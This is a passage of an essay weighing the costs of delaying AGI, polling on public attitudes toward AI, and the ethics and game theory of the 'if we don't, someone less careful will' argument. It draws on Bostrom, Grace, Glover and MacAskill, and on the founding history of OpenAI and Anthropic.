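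All three objectors could say they oppose only the path. The 5% objector is asking for a delay of about a generation, and someone with 40 years to live would have an 87% chance of seeing AGI. Under the 1% condition, that chance falls to 33%, so for most people alive today the result would be the same as a ban. The 0% objector opposes AGI in effect, even if she believes somebody will meet her condition one day. Yudkowsky's suggestion that the safety work could easily take 30 years corresponds to a yearly chance of about 3.3%.

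Nobody knows the true value of *p*, but the length of time a condition has gone unmet is some evidence about it. Suppose we start out thinking a condition is equally likely to be impossible or to have a 5% chance of being met each year. If it is still unmet after 20 years, the probability that it is impossible has risen to 74%, and after 50 years to 93%. Critics would be right to suspect an objector who had not lowered their estimate of *p* over those decades.

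The chance that developers will meet an objector's demands can also change. Research on control raises it, and objectors lower it if they add a new demand each time developers meet an old one. We can therefore learn something about objectors from whether they say in advance what would satisfy them, and whether they support the work that might achieve it.

### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing might save most of them. Bostrom uses this to respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

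Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeded, they would have 1,400, because medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. A launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone would still raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success left people with only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

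Most objectors want to delay the launch rather than prevent it, so *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculates how long to wait while research makes the launch safer. The table shows some of the paper's optimal waiting times.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
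| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The reductions are proportional, so a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year becomes 45% after one year. The best wait is then 9.4 years, when the risk of killing everyone is still about 19% by Bostrom's formula. Another year of research would cut that risk by roughly two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and launching would have had about a four-in-five chance of saving them, so the loss would be about as large as the gain.

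The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years if the risk of death doesn't change with age. But about 62 million people die each year, only about 0.8% of the world's population, because most people are still far from old age. With fewer deaths in the early years, it would be better to wait longer and launch at a lower risk.

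Even as it stands, the model allows for some pauses. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI capability quickly and then, in many cases, pause for months or a few years, when researchers can examine the actual system and safety work achieves the most. He also accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. He thinks their policy would lead to deaths, but he doesn't treat it as opposition to superintelligence itself.

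How much people would lose by waiting for AGI also depends on what medicine could do without it. Bostrom writes that it might make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years if people became confident that treatments would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. He gives no probability for such a breakthrough. Aguirre's proposal for tool AI relies partly on the hope of one.

The calculation counts only people who are alive now. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom also considered future generations. He later summarized the paper as showing that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk, the risk of extinction or permanent ruin. If a good future would last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of it. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it on average, as much as a delay of ten million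 years would lose.

Much of the disagreement about delay therefore depends on how much future people count. In what appears to be his own reply to a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that, all things considered, he would not endorse the focus on existing people. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the dangers humanity faces each year without superintelligence against the one-off danger of launching it. Binder found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

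Existing people also have different interests. Bostrom reasons that those who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he fears the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65. He finds accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and considers Bostrom's paper an example of it.

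A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares the people who would have to end it to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Leaders could keep delaying without any one of them being inconsistent, because if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each generation will have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades.

How likely a pause is to become permanent depends on who imposes it. If the leading developer pauses to work on safety, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a political movement that has made the idea of superintelligence disreputable. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced worldwide prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because nobody anywhere could continue development.

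Objectors can answer that a launch is permanent too. Nobody can undo an extinction the way later generations can repeal a ban that has lasted too long. Delay still harms people who die waiting, since a later repeal doesn't help them. But because a ban can be repealed, the 16% and 50% in the earlier table are not directly comparable with a 16% or 50% chance of killing everyone.

### Whether narrow objections spread

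Some technologists think that public debate can, in effect, only raise or lower support for technology as a whole. A researcher may object to one training method, but voters and legislators hear only that AI is bad and restrict whatever is easiest to restrict. This could reduce the use of AI in medicine without making the most capable models any safer. On this view, an objector's intentions hardly matter, and anyone who wants progress should keep narrow criticisms private.

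Bostrom similarly worries that campaigns for a pause could produce rules that slow useful applications without reducing the serious risks, or polarise people until careful policy becomes impossible. He also worries that if nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may ignore the next warning.

But societies sometimes judge technologies separately. Several countries turned against nuclear power without turning against computers or vaccines. The argument that societies accept or reject technology as a whole would also justify keeping quiet about a real danger, which would leave the public less able to distinguish good technology from bad.

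AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) offers some direct evidence from a survey experiment on data centres, conducted with 1,007 likely US voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. When the choice was between a local data centre with no AI-specific rules and a ban, 57% chose the ban and 21% the data centre. When the data centre came with safety, security and other requirements, support for the same ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred to allow the data centre. Offering people narrow rules made them less inclined to support a ban, contrary to the single-dial argument's prediction. However, a survey can't show how a political movement would develop over several years.

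### What the public distinguishes

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 US adults on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the survey, 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% answered "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

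In Pew Research Center's February survey, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), respondents could also say they were unsure, and 16% did. With that option, only 19% chose "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", but 63% still chose "too quickly". The "too quickly" answer seems fairly firm, though different pollsters carried out the two surveys seven months apart.

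None of this shows what people think of AGI, because they can answer "too fast" whether they want it ten years later or never. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll that distinguished slowing AI development from stopping it, found that Americans wanted only to slow it.

Polls that ask about banning superintelligence outright also find majority support. In an earlier poll reported in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill by Senator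 Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines a pause on AI with a ban on superintelligence. Respondents who liked only one of these measures still had to give a single answer about the whole bill.

People answer differently when they can choose "only once it is safe". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. It described "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and used "superhuman AI" to mean superintelligence. Respondents could say, among other answers, that nobody should ever develop such AI, or that developers should first confirm that it can be controlled and made safe.

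For superhuman AI, 64% chose one of those two answers, but only 30% chose "never". The other 34% would accept it under a condition. The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence cited a 64% figure that appears to be this one, so it includes both people who object to the goal and people who object to the path. For expert-level AI, which is closer to AGI, 56% chose one of the two answers.

Many respondents held views that campaigners might find contradictory. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety, so at least a third supported both. While 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

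When the AI Policy Institute made people choose between policies, they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, but preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The ban would have lasted only until research proved the systems safe, so even the 21% who preferred it to standards did not necessarily oppose AGI permanently. When asked only to agree or disagree, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the forced choices are probably a better guide to their views.

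Bostrom argues that older people have the most to gain from an early launch. Yet in the same survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. He expects such mismatches, because people also care about their grandchildren and disagree about how dangerous AGI is.

### "Doomer" and "anti-AI"

A "doomer" thinks AI will probably end in disaster, while someone who is "anti-AI" doesn't want the technology. In politics, people often apply both labels to anyone who wants to slow or regulate AI. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong.

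Amodei, whose company has faced the same charge, rejects the label "doomer". He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that being called one made him very angry, because his father had died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Häggström places him at the opposite extreme, as an accelerationist.

The label "anti-AI" describes public opinion poorly. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, but Ortutay and Sanders note that about half of adults in the same poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to promote technological innovation. The AI Policy Institute likewise interprets support for a ban more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition.

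A person can also make the forecast without having the wish, or the reverse. Yudkowsky predicts a catastrophe but does not oppose superintelligence as such, while Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject AGI as a research goal without predicting a catastrophe.

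## The argument that someone less careful will build it

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's strategy a "calculated bet". Anthropic builds AI even though it thinks AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

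The bet depends on four premises, in which "we" are whichever developer is making the argument:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not we do.
2. Whoever builds it in our absence will probably be less careful than we are.
3. Our taking part makes a safe outcome more likely.
4. Nothing else we could do would help more.

### What the premises rest on

Several companies are racing to build AGI, and the chips and much of the knowledge they need are widely available. Even Yudkowsky, who wants everyone to stop, has doubted that much time would be gained if only a few developers held back. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) quotes his estimate that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too.

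Grace doubts that a technology's usefulness makes it inevitable. The US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, she notes, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures barely pursue human cloning, though they have no explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes. Useful technologies can also go undeveloped when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

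These cases are weaker evidence about AGI than about technology in general. Investors have far more money in AI than anyone had in strep A vaccines, and a country that delayed its vaccine trials had no reason to fear a rival's vaccine. But the premise that somebody will build AGI without us doesn't specify when. Even if it is true, AGI might arrive three years later without our help, and those three years might be worth more than anything we could achieve by joining.

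The premise about carelessness concerns the developer that would actually come first if we stayed out, not the worst one imaginable. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would most likely replace it at the front. Developers have obvious motives to think poorly of their rivals, but they cannot count on the market to eliminate the careless ones. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years and crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, yet both companies are still giants. The same page calls the more cautious AI companies reckless too, so being more careful than a rival may not be enough.

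The fear of a worse builder can also be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong. From 1935 to 1942, the physicist Leo Szilard pressed for the research that led to the atomic bomb because he feared that German scientists would build one for the Nazis, according to Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*. He had good grounds, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938. But Germany never came close to a bomb, and the United States continued its own project after Germany surrendered, then used the bomb on Japan.

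Even if a developer is right that its rivals are less careful, it might make matters worse by joining the race, because it could speed them up. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who helped write Claude's constitution, considered this when he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He thought the company could help by setting an example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting suitable regulation. He weighed these benefits against its part in worsening the race, bringing AGI closer and building risky systems itself. He concluded that the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it, but he was less sure than he wanted to be.

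The last premise is the easiest to forget. A developer with billions of dollars and hundreds of expert staff could do many things other than join a race, such as research safety methods for everyone's use or campaign for restraint. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a company that feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to end it. A company could do this while building AGI, and Carlsmith thinks a place at the frontier can make its campaigning more effective. But then the company has to show that it takes campaigning for restraint as seriously as competing.

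### When joining lowers the total risk

A little algebra shows what the developer has to believe. Let *R* be the chance of a catastrophe if we stay out. If we join, our rivals may hurry, so let *R′* be the risk if one of them finishes first in that faster race. Let *S* be the risk if we finish first, and *p* our chance of doing so. The total risk if we join is

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*R′*.

Joining helps only if this is less than *R*, which we can rearrange as

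*p*(*R′* − *S*) > *R′* − *R*.

The left side is what we gain by possibly finishing first instead of a rival, and the right side is the extra danger from making rivals hurry.

Suppose *R* is 20%, *R′* is 24% and *S* is 16%. These numbers, like the others in the table, are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. Joining then reduces the danger only if we have more than an even chance of finishing first, because joining adds 4 points of danger and our winning would remove 8.

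| Situation (risk if we stay out: 20%) | *R′* | *S* | *p* | Total risk if we join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We are unlikely to finish first | 24% | 16% | 0.3 | 21.6% |
| We are likely to finish first | 24% | 16% | 0.6 | 19.2% |
| We cut corners to become the likely winner | 26% | 19% | 0.6 | 21.8% |
| We are only slightly safer than our rivals | 24% | 21% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| Our example makes our rivals safer | 19% | 16% | 0.3 | 18.1% |

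A developer with only a 30% chance of winning may be tempted to speed up. In the third row, it does so and doubles its chance of winning, but it also takes more risks and provokes its rivals into doing the same. The total risk is slightly higher than if it had stayed slow, and nearly two points higher than if it had never joined the race.

In the fourth row, the developer is safer than every competitor and still shouldn't have joined. Its risk of 21% is lower than the 24% its rivals now carry, but higher than the 20% they would have carried without it. Even if it were certain to win, joining would raise the risk from 20% to 21%. A developer should therefore compare its own risk with what its rivals' risk would have been had it stayed out. Comparing it with their current risk is valid only if the developer's arrival didn't change how they behave.

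*S* also has to include what happens after we finish first. If we build AGI safely and a careless rival finishes six months later, we may only have postponed the danger. A 5% chance that the rival causes a catastrophe would raise *S* from 16% to 20.2%, and joining would then be a mistake even if we were certain to win. To avoid this, the first developer has to use its lead, perhaps to help rivals build safely or to persuade governments to stop them.

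*R* should be the risk under the best alternative to joining, which may not be doing nothing. Suppose we could lower the risk from 20% to 18% by spending the same money on safety research. Joining with a 60% chance of winning would lower it only to 19.2%, which is better than doing nothing but worse than funding the research.

The numbers are different for a developer already in the race. If it left, its rivals could still use its published methods and would probably hire many of its staff, so their risk might fall only from 24% to 23%. In that case, it should stay if it has more than a one-in-eight chance of finishing first. A developer therefore has a better case for staying if it has done lasting damage by speeding up the race, but this does little to justify having joined.

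### When every developer thinks it is the safest

Any developer that believes it is safer than its rivals can use the "someone else will" argument. Suppose three developers each believe that their own risk is 16%, that their rivals' is 24%, and that they have a 60% chance of finishing first. Each calculates that entering lowers the total risk from 20% to 19.2%, so all three enter.

At most one of the three can be the safest, and their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 180%. If all three are equally careless, each with a risk of 24%, the total risk is 24% whoever wins. By joining, they together increased the danger that each meant to reduce.

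Suppose one of the three developers has a risk of 16% and the other two 24%, but each is equally convinced that it is the one at 16%. A developer with no better evidence than the other two has a one-in-three chance of being right, so it should estimate its own risk as the average of the three, 21.3%. That is higher than the 20% risk if it stays out, so it should not join.

The developers who join are also likely to be those who overestimate how much safer they would make AGI, because people who expect to make it more dangerous, or only a little safer, have less reason to start an AI company. Overconfidence will therefore be more common among those who start one than among everyone who considered it.

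A particular developer may still be right that it is more careful than its rivals. It may have good evidence, such as a comparison by outsiders who have seen how each company tests its models. But it needs evidence that its rivals could not also offer, and sincerity doesn't qualify because they could be just as sincere.

The belief that AGI is coming anyway has the same weakness. If two companies each build it because the other will, each is right about the other. But both might prefer to stop if they expected the other to stop too, and in that case AGI is inevitable only because they expect it to be built. Grace concludes that if the United States would pass laws against dangerous AI but holds back because China would race ahead, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk. China could propose that both slow down, and the United States would agree.

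### The ethics of "if I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers discussed this excuse long before anyone used it about AGI. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of his half of a 1975 symposium with M. J. Scott-Taggart, Jonathan Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover notes that a hired killer or a torturer could say the same. The Oxford Uehiro Centre objects that all such reasoning has "no moral limit to what it can justify".

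Glover separates the claim that a person's act makes no difference from the claim that it makes only a tiny one. He answers the second claim with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover infers that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it. On this view, a researcher whose work brings a dangerous system forward by a day could not excuse it by saying that nobody would notice a day.

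The argument is harder to answer when refusing really would change nothing. A common reply is to ask, "What if everyone did that?" Glover thinks this reply fails. The scientist can say that if everyone took such jobs only when an equally able replacement was waiting, the result would be the same as now. And if the question requires him to ignore what others will do, it can lead to disaster, as when one country disarms alone and its enemy destroys it. *The Difference We Make* (Forcehimes and Semrau, 2015) describes the same difficulty with carbon emissions. People who cut them together achieve a great deal, but someone who cuts them alone makes a sacrifice for no benefit.

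Glover's better answer is that a refusal usually changes more than it seems to. The scientist could do something useful instead, while the other candidates might not. His colleagues may think worse of weapons research if he refuses on principle than if he accepts. Refusing also lets him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. And one refusal can encourage others to refuse, as in a run on a currency, where each person who sells gives others a reason to sell. A respected researcher who leaves an AI company could similarly make it easier for the next one to leave.

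These side effects do not always settle the matter. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family and has no other offers, Glover would let him take the job. Glover rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Someone who acts on that principle avoids taking part in wrongdoing, but other people may suffer as a result.

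Bernard Williams, whose work Glover discusses, thought that judging an act only by its consequences leaves something out. In one of his examples, George can take a job in a chemical weapons factory, and if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will get it. Williams held that George still has a strong reason to refuse, because the job would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, grants this about George but thinks many cases are different. Friedrich Engels, for example, hated his work at a capitalist firm but used his pay to support Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks Engels acted with integrity, because the job served his deepest commitment. A founder who builds AGI to prevent a catastrophe could claim the same integrity, provided that building it does help prevent one.

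MacAskill's main example is an engineer who takes a well-paid job at a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity. If she refused, someone else would take the job and the company would emit just as much carbon dioxide. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. The argument holds only if she does no more harm than her replacement would have.

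That condition fits an employee better than a founder, because an employee who joins an existing company doesn't add a competitor. MacAskill's engineer corresponds to the case where *R′* equals *R*, meaning that joining doesn't make anyone else more dangerous. In that case, any developer safer than its rivals should join, however small its chance of winning. A new AI company is more likely to make its rivals more dangerous, because it competes with them for customers and gives them a reason to hurry.

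MacAskill also cites the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. An AI developer that wants to be first can't do this, because it has to be at least as good as its rivals at building the technology it considers dangerous.

The job may also change the person. MacAskill warns that idealists in lucrative careers may adopt their colleagues' values, and suggests that they commit themselves in advance, for example by signing a legal deed to give money away. Carlsmith also feared that his salary, shares and colleagues' opinions at Anthropic could distort his judgement. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave.

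Arms exporters rely on the same excuse. According to Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond argued that if Britain did not sell weapons to a regime, someone else would. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* answers that a sale can also harm a regime's victims through what it expresses. One country's rifles may simply replace another's, but a second country's sale adds to this expressive harm. This answer applies only partly to AI. When a company known for its caution joins the race, it may persuade others that the race is respectable, which none of its less scrupulous rivals could have done.

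### The race to the top

Amodei justifies Anthropic's existence differently. He has long described its aim as a "Race to the Top", which he insists means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving competitors reasons to copy them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its detailed risk analyses can help the public oversee the whole industry.

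Much of the pressure comes from recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

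In terms of the formula, Amodei is claiming that a developer can make *R′* lower than *R*. Suppose that the rivals' risk is 20%, and that competition from Anthropic adds 4 points while its example removes 5. The rivals' risk is then 19%, and Anthropic has helped even if it never finishes first. If its example removes only 2 points, the rivals' risk rises to 22%. If Anthropic's own risk is 16%, it then needs more than a one-in-three chance of finishing first to justify having joined. The race to the top can therefore justify joining by itself or in combination with the chance that a safer developer finishes first.

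Amodei admits there is "a real tension" because a leading company has more influence over the rest, but its lead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in dealing with this, and has also given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. He says the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and draws its competitors into both races. That might be worthwhile if the top were safe, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", so the other companies speed up while copying a standard that won't protect anyone. He also points to Amodei's concession, in a footnote, that a company can exert some of this influence without being in the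 lead. If so, the race to the top is a weak reason to be first.

He likes the recruiting method but suspects it can mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice because the company values it, and the rival who hears of the praise will overestimate how much candidates care about it.

The mechanism is plausible, and Amodei has been well placed to watch it, but he doesn't say how many practices spread this way or how they affected safety. Competitors will also find it easier to copy a published safety policy, which costs little and impresses recruits, than a six-month delay in releasing a model, which is expensive and may drive recruits away. Influence can also weaken safety practices. When Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, it gave any competitor that had felt pressure to match them a reason to relax.

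### Slowing down as a real option

Grace wrote her essay in December 2022 because people who feared AI seemed willing to try almost anything except slowing it down. They had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but considered it hopelessly ambitious to persuade people not to build a bad one. She asked them to judge both goals by the same standard.

She answers the fear of losing the race partly by arguing that it may not be an arms race. In her version of an arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and whoever has more weapons takes the other side's 10 units. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a 50% chance that both sides lose everything if anybody builds AI. The table shows the average results, with player 1's result first.

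| | Player 2 holds back | Player 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| Player 1 builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

The game is now a stag hunt, in which player 1 does best by matching player 2's choice. If player 2 builds, player 1 should build too, since −6 is better than −10, and if player 2 holds back, player 1 should hold back, since 0 is better than −1.

The result depends on the chance of disaster, *d*. Building alone yields 9 − 20*d* on average, which is positive only if *d* is below 45%. If the other player builds, building too is worthwhile as long as *d* is below 90%. With Grace's payoffs, the game is an ordinary arms race when *d* is below 45% and a stag hunt when *d* is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither player should build even if the other does.

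The 45% threshold is high because Grace's simple payoffs make extinction no worse than losing to the other side. If extinction is ten times as bad, building alone yields 9 − 110*d*, and the stag hunt begins at a risk of about 8%. In the surveys Grace cites, the typical AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%. On these assumptions, people who accept that estimate could reasonably disagree about whether they are in an arms race. The stag hunt's upper limit stays at 90%, because a player who holds back while the other builds faces the same risk of extinction.

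In a more complicated model, Grace lets each player divide its effort between safety and speed. She describes a case in which most people would expect racing to be right. The other side puts all its effort into speed and would make somewhat worse use of AGI than you would, and unsafe AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. In the model, your best choice is still to work entirely on safety, even though you then have no chance of winning. The other side benefits from half of your safety work, so it wins with a system halfway to full safety, which is better than if you had won with an unsafe one. Other assumptions favour racing, and Grace claims only that it is not obvious whether to race.

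The result depends on whether the other side would use your research. Someone can still prefer to race if they doubt that it would, or if they think the other side's rule would be a disaster even with a safe AGI. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) stresses another difference from an ordinary arms race, which is that the AI could win instead of either side.

She suggests mostly undramatic ways to slow down. Researchers could agree in advance when to suspend a line of work, as biologists did with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Companies could publish fewer results that help their competitors. Funders could move money from building larger models to understanding existing ones, and governments could limit the supply of chips. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admits she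 has little evidence for this.

Even a delay of a year or two could matter. Safety researchers would have more time to work, and relations between governments might improve. Public opinion can also shift quickly when the evidence changes, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic, so people who had secured a one-year delay might persuade others to extend it.

Amodei has since moved somewhat closer to her position. He still rejects a pause, but he now wants the whole industry to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. He therefore accepts that developers and governments can influence the speed of AI, which people who call AGI inevitable often seem to deny.

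The strongest objections to slowing down concern its timing. If chips keep improving during a delay, developers might advance suddenly when it ends, which would give everyone less time to adapt. And if safety research works best on systems that are nearly dangerous, a developer with a small lead should wait until it has such systems before slowing down, as Bostrom also advises. Grace thinks these arguments could go either way. She tentatively guessed that people should try to slow AI down, but she was more confident that they should stop dismissing the idea without thinking about it.

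## Why developers think their rivals are less safe, and whether they are

Developers who say that someone less careful will build AGI usually have someone particular in mind. For Sam Altman in 2015, it was Google. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk on May 25 that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from court documents, along with a later one in which OpenAI's founders distrust each other for much the same reasons.

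### How each developer became the next one's rival

DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, seemed unlikely to ignore the dangers of AI, since one of its founders, Shane Legg, had called AI his number one risk for the century in 2011. Musk says he was alarmed by the attitude of Google's co-founder Larry Page. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's testimony about a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk testified that when he worried about the risks, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life-forms. He told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult. This is Musk's own account of the conversation, given eleven years later in a lawsuit against a competitor.

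The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* confirm that Musk was afraid at the time, though more of DeepMind's power than of an accident. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, he wrote to its co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". If DeepMind won, he wrote, it would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The founders objected to a few people controlling AGI, but they were willing to have that control themselves. In his first plan for governing OpenAI, also in the archives, Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" and proposed that a foundation own the technology. Where it was not obvious how to use it for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires.

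OpenAI soon faced the charge its founders had made against Google. On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, accepted part of the argument. He wrote that if AI suddenly became much more capable, open publication could help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe system. He thought OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

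By September 2017 OpenAI's founders distrusted one another. They had realised that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and Musk wanted control of the company that would replace it. Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk in an email that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create "an AGI dictatorship". They said they feared it too, so they thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. In the same email they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied that he had had enough, and left the board in 2018.

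Altman testified in May 2026 that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's recollection that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, Musk said maybe he should pass it to his children.

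Three more companies came out of OpenAI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei later said of his departure that a company's leaders need sincere motives, and that people who work for leaders without them are contributing to something bad. In September 2026, he said Anthropic had looked for a middle way between not building AI, which would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which would be reckless.

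In March 2023, Musk registered xAI and signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. He complained that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct, which he considered a form of lying. He proposed instead an AI that sought the truth about the universe, and he expected it to spare humanity because people are an interesting part of the universe. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after voting as a board member to dismiss Altman. He then co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to make safe superintelligence its only product and to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

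On May 18, 2026, a jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI because he had filed them too late (Local News Matters, *The jury leaves us hanging*). The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The testimony damaged both sides somewhat, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded that any AI leader would find it hard to claim the moral high ground.

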